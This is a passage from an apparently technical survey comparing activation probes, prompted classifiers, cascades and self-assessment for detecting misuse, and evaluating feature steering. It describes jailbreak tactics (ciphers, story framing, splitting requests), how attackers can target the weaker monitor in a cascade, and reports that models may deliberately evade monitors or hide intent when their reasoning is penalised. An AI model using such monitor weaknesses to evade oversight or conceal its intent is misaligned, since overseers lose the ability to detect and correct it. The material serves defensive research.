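| What does it read? | Activations | The prompt, the reply or both | The conversation, as the model has already processed it |
| Does it share the model's misreadings? | Probably, in part | Only where it makes the same mistake | Probably |
| Does it give a reason? | No | If asked for one | Yes, in one sentence |
| How much computation does it add? | Almost none | Often a lot | Little |

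Developers have measured the costs, and the entries on inputs and reasons follow from how the monitors and classifiers are designed. The entries on shared misreadings are inferences from indirect evidence.

A user might use a cipher to hide a request for help with a break-in. If the monitored model can decode the request, its activations may contain the decoded version, and a probe may detect it even when a smaller text classifier can't decode the text. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against attacks in cipher. If the monitored model can't decode the request, the probe will probably miss it too, but then the model is unlikely to be much help with the break-in.

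Internal monitors depend on the model, which is a disadvantage when a user misleads it. If a user persuades the model that a break-in is a scene in a play, its activations may represent a scene in a play, and a probe trained on plain requests may give a low score. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) raises this objection to self-assessment. Small moderation models understand less context, but they are isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model. Self-assessment works on such a prompt only if asking the model to look back on the conversation makes it stop accepting the attacker's framing. O'Shei expects companies to keep separate controls that the model can't bypass through persuasion.

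The objection is weaker for probes, because activations can carry information that the model doesn't act on. The DeepMind probe for harmful intent ranked disguised requests almost perfectly, and its labels didn't depend on whether the model refused. A separate text classifier also reads the attacker's words, and they may mislead it in the same way.

Internal monitors and text classifiers differ in cost by orders of magnitude. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes each request about 25% more expensive to run. The study assumes that a simple probe adds 0.1%, but this figure is only illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the model. Self-assessment added less than 2% on real traffic,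 according to Ifeng.

An operator can trade misses against false alarms more easily with a probe's score than with a written verdict, because the operator can simply move the score's threshold. A prompted language model often returns only "harmful" or "harmless", so the operator has to change the prompt or work out the probability the model assigned to each answer.

### A probe and a prompted model on the same attacks

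In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same test prompts. The probe takes the highest average score over any ten neighbouring tokens. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a fixed instruction to detect cyberattacks.

| Test prompts | Error counted | Selected probe | Prompted Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
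| Long ordinary prompts | False alarms | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | False alarms | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations of several turns | False alarms | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | Misses | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks in known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.41% | 8.74% |
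| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | Misses | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The two monitors missed the same share of short attacks, but they differed in which harmless prompts they flagged. The probe flagged about half as many legitimate security questions as Flash and more than twice as many short ordinary prompts. Changing either monitor's threshold would not make the two patterns match, because a higher threshold would reduce both kinds of false alarm.

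The probe's advantage on security questions may come from its training rather than its access to activations. Its training data included such questions labelled by experts, whereas Flash had only an instruction to follow. A text classifier trained on the same examples might have done as well.

The probe missed almost twice as many attacks that build up over several turns as Flash did, even though it had seen conversations of this kind in training, so training doesn't explain the gap. In these attacks the harmful intent becomes clear only over the whole conversation, so there may be no ten tokens that reveal it, whereas Flash can relate an early question to a later one. The same explanation fits the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, which are usually fixed alterations, such as an added string of text, and often leave the request itself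 intact. The manipulative text may also have influenced Flash, which reads it as part of its own prompt. These explanations are interpretation, since the study measured the error rates and not their causes.

Some of the differences could also be due to chance. The miss rates on long attacks match 7 and 14 misses among 231 prompts, and a difference of seven prompts is weak evidence. The false alarm rates on security questions match 10 and 21 false alarms among 149. The miss rates on attacks over several turns match 68 and 35 misses among 259, so that difference is much more likely to be real. Kramár and colleagues also suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors.

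When the team combined all these errors, weighting false alarms in ordinary traffic most heavily, Flash had a lower total error than the selected probe (2.04% versus 2.64%). The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes the Gemini probes as matching or outperforming Flash, which is true for several kinds of prompt but not for the overall error. The better argument for the probe is that it came close to Flash's overall error at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

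Text monitors also vary considerably. Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, missed 55.41% of the long attacks and flagged 25.50% of the legitimate security questions. Long prompts are therefore a problem for some text monitors as well as for probes. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash on every kind of harmless prompt but missed more attacks of every kind, so it seems to have been more lenient rather than less able. The team tried eight other instructions for the prompted monitors, but none improved them significantly.

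### What a second check does to false alarms

An operator could use the differences between monitors to reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of a service with a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Now suppose the service passes only the flagged conversations to another monitor, which catches 90% of harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 5%. This monitor flags 81 of the 90 harmful conversations and about 500 of the 10,000 harmless ones. About one flag in seven is now correct, but the service misses nine more harmful conversations.

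| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one monitor | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After a second, independent check | 81 | about 500 | 14% |
| After a second check with related errors | 81 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |

The middle row assumes that the two monitors err independently, which is optimistic. The 10,000 false alarms are the harmless conversations that looked most like attacks, such as novelists' questions about lock-picking. If the other monitor reacts to the same words, it may flag half of them, which leaves the 5,000 false alarms in the last row. Its false-positive rate on all traffic could still be 5%, because these 5,000 could be among the about 50,000 harmless conversations it would flag on its own. To find out how useful a second check is, an operator has to test it on conversations that the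 first monitor has already flagged.

Shared misses matter more when either monitor can raise an alarm alone, because the pair then misses only what both monitors miss. This setup also flags far more harmless conversations, nearly 60,000 in the example if the false alarms are independent.

The Gemini results give separate error rates for the probe and Flash, so they don't show how many misses the two share. If the two missed multi-turn attacks independently, about 3.5% of those attacks would get past both. If the probe missed every attack that Flash missed, 13.5% would.

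Some deployed filters have flagged even basic questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade in Claude Fable 5. The model later answered the same question normally. Classifiers can also trigger milder responses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when a classifier suspects a request for spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply.

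Tests on synthetic data can understate the problem of false positives. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that, in a test on synthetic data, a classifier caught 94.8% of questions about nuclear weapons with no false positives, and that 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test exchanges were harmful, whereas such exchanges are rare in real use. By Gao's formula, even a few hundred harmless cases without a false positive can't rule out a false-positive rate just under 1%.

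### Combining a cheap monitor with an expensive one

In a cascade, a cheap monitor decides the clear cases and an expensive one decides the rest. Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with prompted Gemini models, using two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

- If the probe's score is at or below t₀, the prompt passes.
- If the score is at or above t₁, the system flags the prompt.
- If the score lies between them, the language model decides.

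A simple version puts the two thresholds at equal distances on either side of the probe's usual threshold. The team also chose them separately, which lets an operator be more careful about clearing prompts than about flagging them, or the reverse.

A cascade can be more accurate than either of its parts. Here is an example with invented error rates.

| | Share of prompts | Probe's error rate | Language model's error rate |
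|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's score is extreme | 92% | 1% | 2% |
| The probe's score is in between | 8% | 20% | 8% |

Alone, the probe is wrong on 0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 20% = 2.52% of prompts, and the language model on 0.92 × 2% + 0.08 × 8% = 2.48%. The cascade uses the probe for the 92% of prompts where the probe's scores are extreme and the language model for the other 8%, so it is wrong on 0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 8% = 1.56%. This lower error rate depends on the probe being more reliable than the language model where the probe's scores are extreme. If the language model were better on both groups, the cascade would save money but not reduce errors.

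The Gemini cascade seems to have worked this way. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. Sending many more prompts to Flash increased the error, as one would expect if Flash's classifications then replaced the probe's on cases where the probe was more accurate. The team also reports a cascade that outperformed Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost.

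However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also picked the best setting from a curve of test results, which probably makes it look slightly better than it would on new data. The cost saving is too large to doubt, but the accuracy gain over Flash is much less certain, though plausible.

### Anthropic's cheap monitors and their successors

Cunningham and colleagues tested similar combinations on requests for help with biological weapons. They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 questions disguised in various ways and 2,500 prompts that hired attackers had used to get harmful answers from a Claude model. The team measured performance with a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives each tenfold range equal weight.

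For comparison, the researchers trained text classifiers of several sizes on the same data. The table gives each cost as a fraction of the cost of running the monitored model, and the costs in its left half are partly based on illustrative assumptions.

| Monitor that reuses the model's computation | Cost | Text classifier with similar performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | None: worse than the smallest one | 0.6% |
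| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between the second smallest and the next size up | 2% to 9% |
| Probe after an added question about biological weapons | 3% | Between the second smallest and the next size up | 2% to 9% |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier | 4.25% | The second largest | 25% |

None of these monitors reused a research artifact. The probes reused only the technique, with new weights trained for the task. The retrained layer also builds on what the monitored model has already computed, but it isn't really an interpretability tool.

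The team then used the cheap monitors to screen prompts for a classifier as large as the monitored model itself. The cost of such a system is

total cost = cost of the cheap monitor + f × cost of the large classifier

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the cheap monitor passes on. With a probe at 0.1%, a large classifier at 100% and f = 5%, the total is 5.1%. The best cheap monitors cut the cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance.

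Some of these cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the two stages' errors were uncorrelated, so the monitor cleared many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged, but few attacks that it would have caught. This is their explanation for the overall scores, not a count of shared errors, but it is hard to see how the combination could have done better if both stages had made the same mistakes.

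The arrangement has a weakness that average scores don't capture. The large classifier never receives a prompt that the monitor has cleared, so an attacker only has to get past the monitor, which is the weaker of the two. The people who wrote the attack prompts in the test data were targeting other defences and knew nothing about these monitors. Cunningham and colleagues therefore say that performance could be worse against people who target the monitors directly. Kramár and colleagues write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

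Anthropic's classifiers of January 2026 went through much more of this kind of testing. The company had previously used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers could evade these by splitting a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless, or by obtaining a reply that made no sense without the prompt. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a single "exchange classifier" that reads each reply together with its prompt. This classifier cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computation.

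The company then put a probe in front to reduce the cost. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the probe reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and averages its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens. Its training puts extra weight on the tokens that look most harmful, so the probe isn't penalised for scoring the start of a conversation as harmless. Without either the averaging or the weighting, about three times as many attacks succeeded.

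On its own, this probe was about as robust as a Claude Haiku 4.5 model trained as a text classifier for the task. When Anthropic combined their scores with nearly equal weights, fewer attacks succeeded than against either one alone. This is the most direct evidence so far that internal monitors and text classifiers fail on somewhat different inputs, because averaging two monitors that make the same errors would not help.

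In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the combined monitor. Out of a million exchanges, the system would check about 55,000 a second time and refuse about 500, compared with 3,800 refusals under the earlier classifiers. A wrong flag from the probe only uses some extra computation, so the probe can flag far more exchanges than would be tolerable if every flag led to a refusal.

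The complete system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. The attackers hired to test it found about 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the exchange classifier and 0.019 for the older system. In more than 1,700 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works for nearly any forbidden question. Anthropic again reused only the technique. The results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where harmless requests are probably easier to distinguish from attacks than in computer security.

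### Checking a conversation after the reply

Anthropic's self-assessment, published in October 2026, reuses no research artifact or interpretability technique. Zhang and colleagues found that, on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of those the stronger classifier had marked as high priority.

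Both figures measure agreement with another text monitor. Harmful conversations that both monitors overlooked don't count as misses, and some of the remaining 22% may be the stronger classifier's own false alarms. If the two monitors tend to misread conversations in the same way, the figures will look better than the real performance.

The results support the claim that self-assessment improves with the model. Ifeng reports that in a test on four models of different sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, with false positives held at 1%. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues more generally that misuse detection is a capability, so stronger models should be better at it. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more attacks than Flash but also raised fewer false alarms, so it isn't a clear counterexample. The Claude comparison is more informative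 because it holds the false-positive rate constant.

Self-assessment also seems to work well on kinds of harm missing from its training data. Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested the model on the missing category. Detection hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to over 90%. A probe trained without such examples would have less to draw on, although the model's result is unsurprising because it presumably also learned about fraud outside its safety training.

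Self-assessment reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% when used as a live filter, so Anthropic runs it in the background and examines accounts that receive several serious flags in a day.

Collecting flags by account also helps with the base-rate problem. Suppose a harmless account has 100 conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. It will receive one false flag on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. An account with 100 harmful conversations would receive about 78 flags. Ifeng reports that in one investigation, the system found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

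The independence assumption can fail here too. A security company may spend all day asking questions that resemble attacks, and a monitor that wrongly flags one of them will probably wrongly flag many. The company could then look worse than an actual attacker who makes only a few requests. The explanation with each flag should help reviewers recognise these cases.

### Layers for monitoring a company's own agents

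In October 2026, OpenAI described a layered system that monitors its own agents for misbehaviour. Activation probes form "Layer 0", which comes before review by models and people. *Rogue AI agents*, a commentary, adds that the probes inspect activations at every token the model produces and pass on concerning signals.

OpenAI describes these probes as classifiers for monitoring, so it most likely reused the technique rather than an existing dictionary or circuit map. The layers are ordered by the same logic as the misuse cascades. Because false alarms add up over a long run, the probes' signals are better for starting an investigation than for stopping an agent.

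Error rates are harder to establish for such a system than for a misuse filter, because real cases are rare and nobody has a complete list of them. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people attack the system. An earlier version flagged everything that employees had independently reported, and some behaviour they had not. In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one reader called employee reports a low bar. Employees can report only what they notice, and a monitor is supposed to find what they miss. The audits of current traffic are therefore important, because they can reveal cases that no employee reported and no monitor flagged.

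In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI describes the model's alignment, rather than monitoring, as the main way to avoid harm from misalignment in large-scale external use. OpenAI values monitoring chiefly for making misbehaviour more visible. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the same documentation, reports from sabotage tests that a capable model may deliberately evade monitors. Error rates from ordinary cases don't cover that possibility.

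This is one reason developers try to keep a monitor out of training. If they penalised a model whenever a monitor flagged it, the model could learn to behave better, or it could learn to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in models' written reasoning didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent. The same could happen with a probe, because training changes the activations that the probe reads. Keeping a monitor out of training also lets developers use it to check whether the training worked. Self-assessment does require training, but Anthropic rewards the model for accurate assessments rather than favourable ones. In the first stage of that training, the company also corrected the model only on the assessment, not on the conversation before it.

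## Changing a model's behaviour with features and circuits

Steering changes the computation that produces a model's answer, so a steering mistake reaches the user directly, whereas a wrong flag from a monitor does no harm until someone acts on it.

Steering also requires a direction that helps cause the behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues found that features a probe relies on may have little effect on the model's answer.

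The strength of the intervention also has to suit every input. If 100 of a million daily conversations are harmful, a steering vector that is always on alters the 999,900 harmless ones as well.

### Choosing a dose

An operator can add a fixed multiple of a feature's direction, hold the feature at a fixed value, or remove the direction. Suppose adding a refusal feature's direction once raises the feature's activity by 1. The model refuses when the activity is at least 4, and its text becomes garbled above 8.

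| Prompt | Unchanged | Add 3 | Add 7 | Hold at 5 | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a break-in | 2, answers | 5, refuses | 9, garbled | 5, refuses | 0, answers |
| The same plan, worded as a riddle | 1, answers | 4, refuses | 8, refuses | 5, refuses | 0, answers |
| Which lock to buy | 0, answers | 3, answers | 7, refuses | 5, refuses | 0, answers |

Adding 3 works on all three prompts. Adding 7 is too much, because the model then refuses to help the customer who wants a lock and produces nonsense for the first prompt.

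Adding a vector raises the feature by the same amount on every prompt, so it can't correct the prompts' order. If a novelist's question about lock-picking started at 1.5, any addition large enough to make the model refuse the riddle would make it refuse the novelist too. In this toy model, steering only lowers the model's threshold for refusing. Holding the feature at 5 is even cruder, since it erases the feature's differences between prompts. Removing a direction doesn't require choosing a strength, but it only makes sense for a direction behind unwanted behaviour. Here it would leave the model unable to refuse anything.

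In a real model, later layers combine the feature with much other information, so adjusting the feature by the same amount can affect two prompts differently. Choosing the amount therefore requires experiments.

### Anthropic's test on social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the effects of steering, after demonstrations such as the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and politics from a Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, steered each at strengths between −20 and 20, and tested the model on 11 kinds of bias and two sets of knowledge questions. For all 29 features, accuracy remained fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

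Some features had roughly the effects you would expect from their labels. Raising "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and age bias by 17%, without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. Other features had surprising effects. Raising "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, so an operator who raised it to reduce bias would have made the model more biased. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by about 4%.

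Turning up a feature may not produce the behaviour its label suggests. The results come from an old model and multiple-choice questions, with only ten sampled answers per question. In a small additional experiment, prompts produced the intended effect about as often as features did, which raises the question of whether steering offers anything that a good prompt doesn't.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

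AxBench, a benchmark introduced in 2025, addresses that question with 500 concepts. The model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work a concept, such as baseball, into its answer. A second language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

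An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. An answer that keeps mentioning baseball but ignores the instruction scores 0, so the benchmark penalises overshooting. Prompting did much better than steering with SAE features and also beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels may explain part of the dictionaries' weak result. They matched features from public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompts.

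Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting a little unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. That is a fair objection when judging the quality of dictionaries, but an operator can simply use the prompt. The comparison also favours features in one respect, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept whichever ones matched some tag well, while an operator needs a feature for one particular behaviour and may not find a good one. They call steering "controlled" damage and think it is less useful in production than in research.

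AxBench measures few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. It compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2. Any steering method that made the model express the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt did also caused more side effects overall. Here are some results for the smaller model, in points on the 0-to-2 scale.

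| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance to the instruction, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Learned vector whose strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Vector generated by a second network | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

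The learned vector put more of the concept into the answers than the prompt did, but it reduced their relevance by more than four times as much. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the answers usually still expressed the concept, but for 11 of the 13 methods shown, they lost more relevance than in English. An operator who tested steering only in English would underestimate the loss of relevance in these languages.

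Methods that learn an intervention from examples of the desired output generally balanced effect and damage better than methods that use averages or ready-made SAE features. As with detection, tools trained for the task did better than directions taken from a research artifact.

These experiments don't cover every reason to steer. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, object that small changes to prompts meant to reduce bias alter their effect, and that fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and can make a model forget things. A safety control also has to withstand users who try to talk the model out of following its system prompt, and those users can't delete a vector that the operator adds to the activations. Testing how well steering withstands them requires real attacks.

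### Making a model refuse more often

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already gone through extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and recorded which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The team held these features at a high value, one at a time, on 250 other prompts and picked the one that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests.

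They then compared the model steered at two strengths with the unsteered model and with a system prompt that asked the model to consider safety before answering. The multi-turn attacks covered five topics, including malware.

| | Unsteered | Safety prompt | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Attacks over several turns that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
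| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The feature clearly affects refusal, and one example was enough to find it. On single prompts, steering with it increased refusals far more than the safety prompt did. But against attacks over several turns, the safety prompt worked at least as well as steering, with almost no loss of knowledge or mathematical ability. At the higher steering strength, the model's score on the knowledge questions fell close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

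The team found no case in which the steered model refused a knowledge or maths question, so excessive caution doesn't explain the loss in accuracy. The model got more questions wrong, and on multiple-choice questions it picked C far more often than the other answers. Steering with a feature for Western philosophy, which has nothing to do with safety, could reduce accuracy even more. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a single feature to a high value rather than from a special conflict between safety and ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering also raised refusals of harmful prompts from about 60% to 80% and lowered accuracy on the knowledge questions from 68% to 59%.

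Phi-3 Mini is a small model, and a larger dictionary might contain a more precise refusal feature. But the size of the loss shows why an operator can't judge steering by the target behaviour alone.

### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

The best evidence that a dictionary feature can drive harmful behaviour comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples makes it harmful on unrelated subjects. For instance, a model trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance may suggest illegal schemes to someone who needs money. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of about 6,000 bad answers each to find out what had changed inside such models.

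"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on ordinary pre-training text. The researchers measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the fine-tuning that made the model misaligned, and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned answers.

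The strongest of the ten features is most active on speech by morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o raised the misalignment score from 0 to 57%, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed their misalignment. Because the team tested both directions, this is much better evidence of causation than a correlation between a feature and bad behaviour.

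Even so, different features produced different kinds of harm. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. None of the ten features reproduced the full pattern of harmful behaviour seen in any badly trained model, so switching off one feature may leave other harmful behaviour in place.

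The steering strengths also suited an experiment better than a product. For each feature, the team used the highest strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%, but a 10% rate would be too high for a customer service system.

### Forecasting side effects

Measuring every side effect of every candidate direction takes a lot of work. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did this for 67 behaviours on three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They tested each direction at several strengths that kept the text coherent, and generated about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

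Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average, depending on the model. A typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the strongest exceeded a full point on the smallest model. Steering in random directions changed scores by less than 0.01 points, so disturbing the activations alone doesn't explain these effects. Much of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed that pattern from the data.

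The side effects between two behaviours can also have opposite signs. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% showed this pattern.

Steering with a new direction can affect other behaviours even when their directions are dissimilar to it, which undermines a common safety check that assumes otherwise. Similarity is the same whichever direction comes first, so it can't predict when two directions will have opposite effects on each other's behaviours. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

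Ong and colleagues therefore tried to predict what the later layers do to a steering vector. From ordinary, unsteered text, they fitted a matrix W that maps activations at the steering layer to activations a few layers later. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at that later layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is

predicted effect = (W v) · r

Suppose v = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so a similarity check would predict no effect. If the intervening layers turn v into W v = (0.5, −2), the forecast is the dot product of W v and r, which is −2, so steering should suppress the behaviour.

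The method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it ranked in the largest tenth, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted size less accurately, since size depends mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes in general. An operator could use these predictions to decide what to test first, but they can't replace the tests, because roughly a quarter of the directions were wrong.

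In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) examined the related question of whether a developer can tell in advance which features in an existing dictionary will steer cleanly. For each of four models, Duan took 300 features from a dictionary and added each feature's direction at the last token of various texts. Duan measured how consistently each feature pushed the model's next-token scores in the same direction across texts (stability), and how many later features changed relative to the size of the effect on those scores.

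Duan then predicted both from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles its neighbours in the dictionary, which features are often active together and how strongly the direction affects next-token scores. On new texts, the features predicted to do best steered more cleanly, but not in the same way on every model.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean and predicted messy | Other features moved per unit of effect, predicted clean and predicted messy |
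|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 and 0.54 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.71 (could be chance) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 and 0.21 (could be chance) | 0.43 and 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 and 0.21 (could be chance) | 0.21 and 0.28 |

A stability of 1 would mean that the feature always pushed in the same direction. On the two larger models, even the features predicted to be clean fell far short of 1. The most useful predictor also changed from one model to the next, and a larger dictionary for the same Llama model made the screening less reliable. The groups contained only 25 to 32 features each, and the study measured effects on next-token scores and other features, not the quality of whole answers. The method could shorten a list of candidates, but a developer would have to refit it for each model and dictionary and still test the features it selected.

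### Removing an unwanted cue with a circuit

Side effects might be smaller if developers knew how a feature fits into the rest of the computation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this idea to repair a classifier built on Pythia 70M, a very small language model. The classifier was supposed to identify whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, but in its training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could succeed on this data by recognising gender instead of profession.

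To find the features behind the classifier's decisions, the team estimated what would happen if each one were absent. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they used the slope of the output, which is how quickly it changes as the feature's activity changes:

effect of removing a feature ≈ −(slope × activity)

If a feature for the word "she" has an activity of 4 and the score for "nurse" rises by 0.5 per unit of activity, removing the feature should lower the score by about 2. This estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with the activity, so the team averaged the slope over ten points between zero and the actual activity.

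A person then inspected the influential features and deleted those unrelated to profession. The researchers called this procedure *Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming*, or SHIFT. They tested the edited classifier on data in which gender no longer predicted profession. On such data, the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender only about half the time.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Output matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
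|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deleting features and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired and retrained classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data, although the person who edited it had no balanced examples. Editing a classifier this way could be valuable when developers can't collect examples that separate a good reason for a classification from a bad one.

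However, the post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple to validate the method. Gender in a biography shows up largely in single words, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives features that detect feminine pronouns as an example of what a person would delete. A developer could get much of the same benefit by removing such words from the text. An unwanted cue that depends on the meaning of a whole conversation would be a harder test.

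### Why circuit maps don't yet work as filters

SHIFT edits a classifier once, before anyone uses it. A live filter would have to check each new request, and the most detailed circuit maps are poorly suited to that. An attribution graph, for instance, maps how a model produced its answer to one prompt. It can help a researcher explain why the model complied with that request, but it doesn't provide a rule for the next one, where the model may use other features to reach the same harmful answer.

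Marks and colleagues mapped the circuits Pythia 70M uses to produce singular or plural verbs in four types of sentence. Two of the circuits overlapped considerably, but the other two had less in common with them. A filter built from one circuit could therefore miss the same skill in a sentence with a different structure. This problem could be worse for filters on harmful requests, which vary far more than verb endings do.

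The maps are also incomplete, because whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct enters the graph as error nodes, which nobody can label. In the grammar study, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on average, but the 86-node circuit that the team labelled by hand for one type of sentence accounted for only 21%. When the team deleted the error nodes from the main stream of activations, the model's performance collapsed. The error nodes therefore contain information the model needs, and a harmful computation could run through them undetected.

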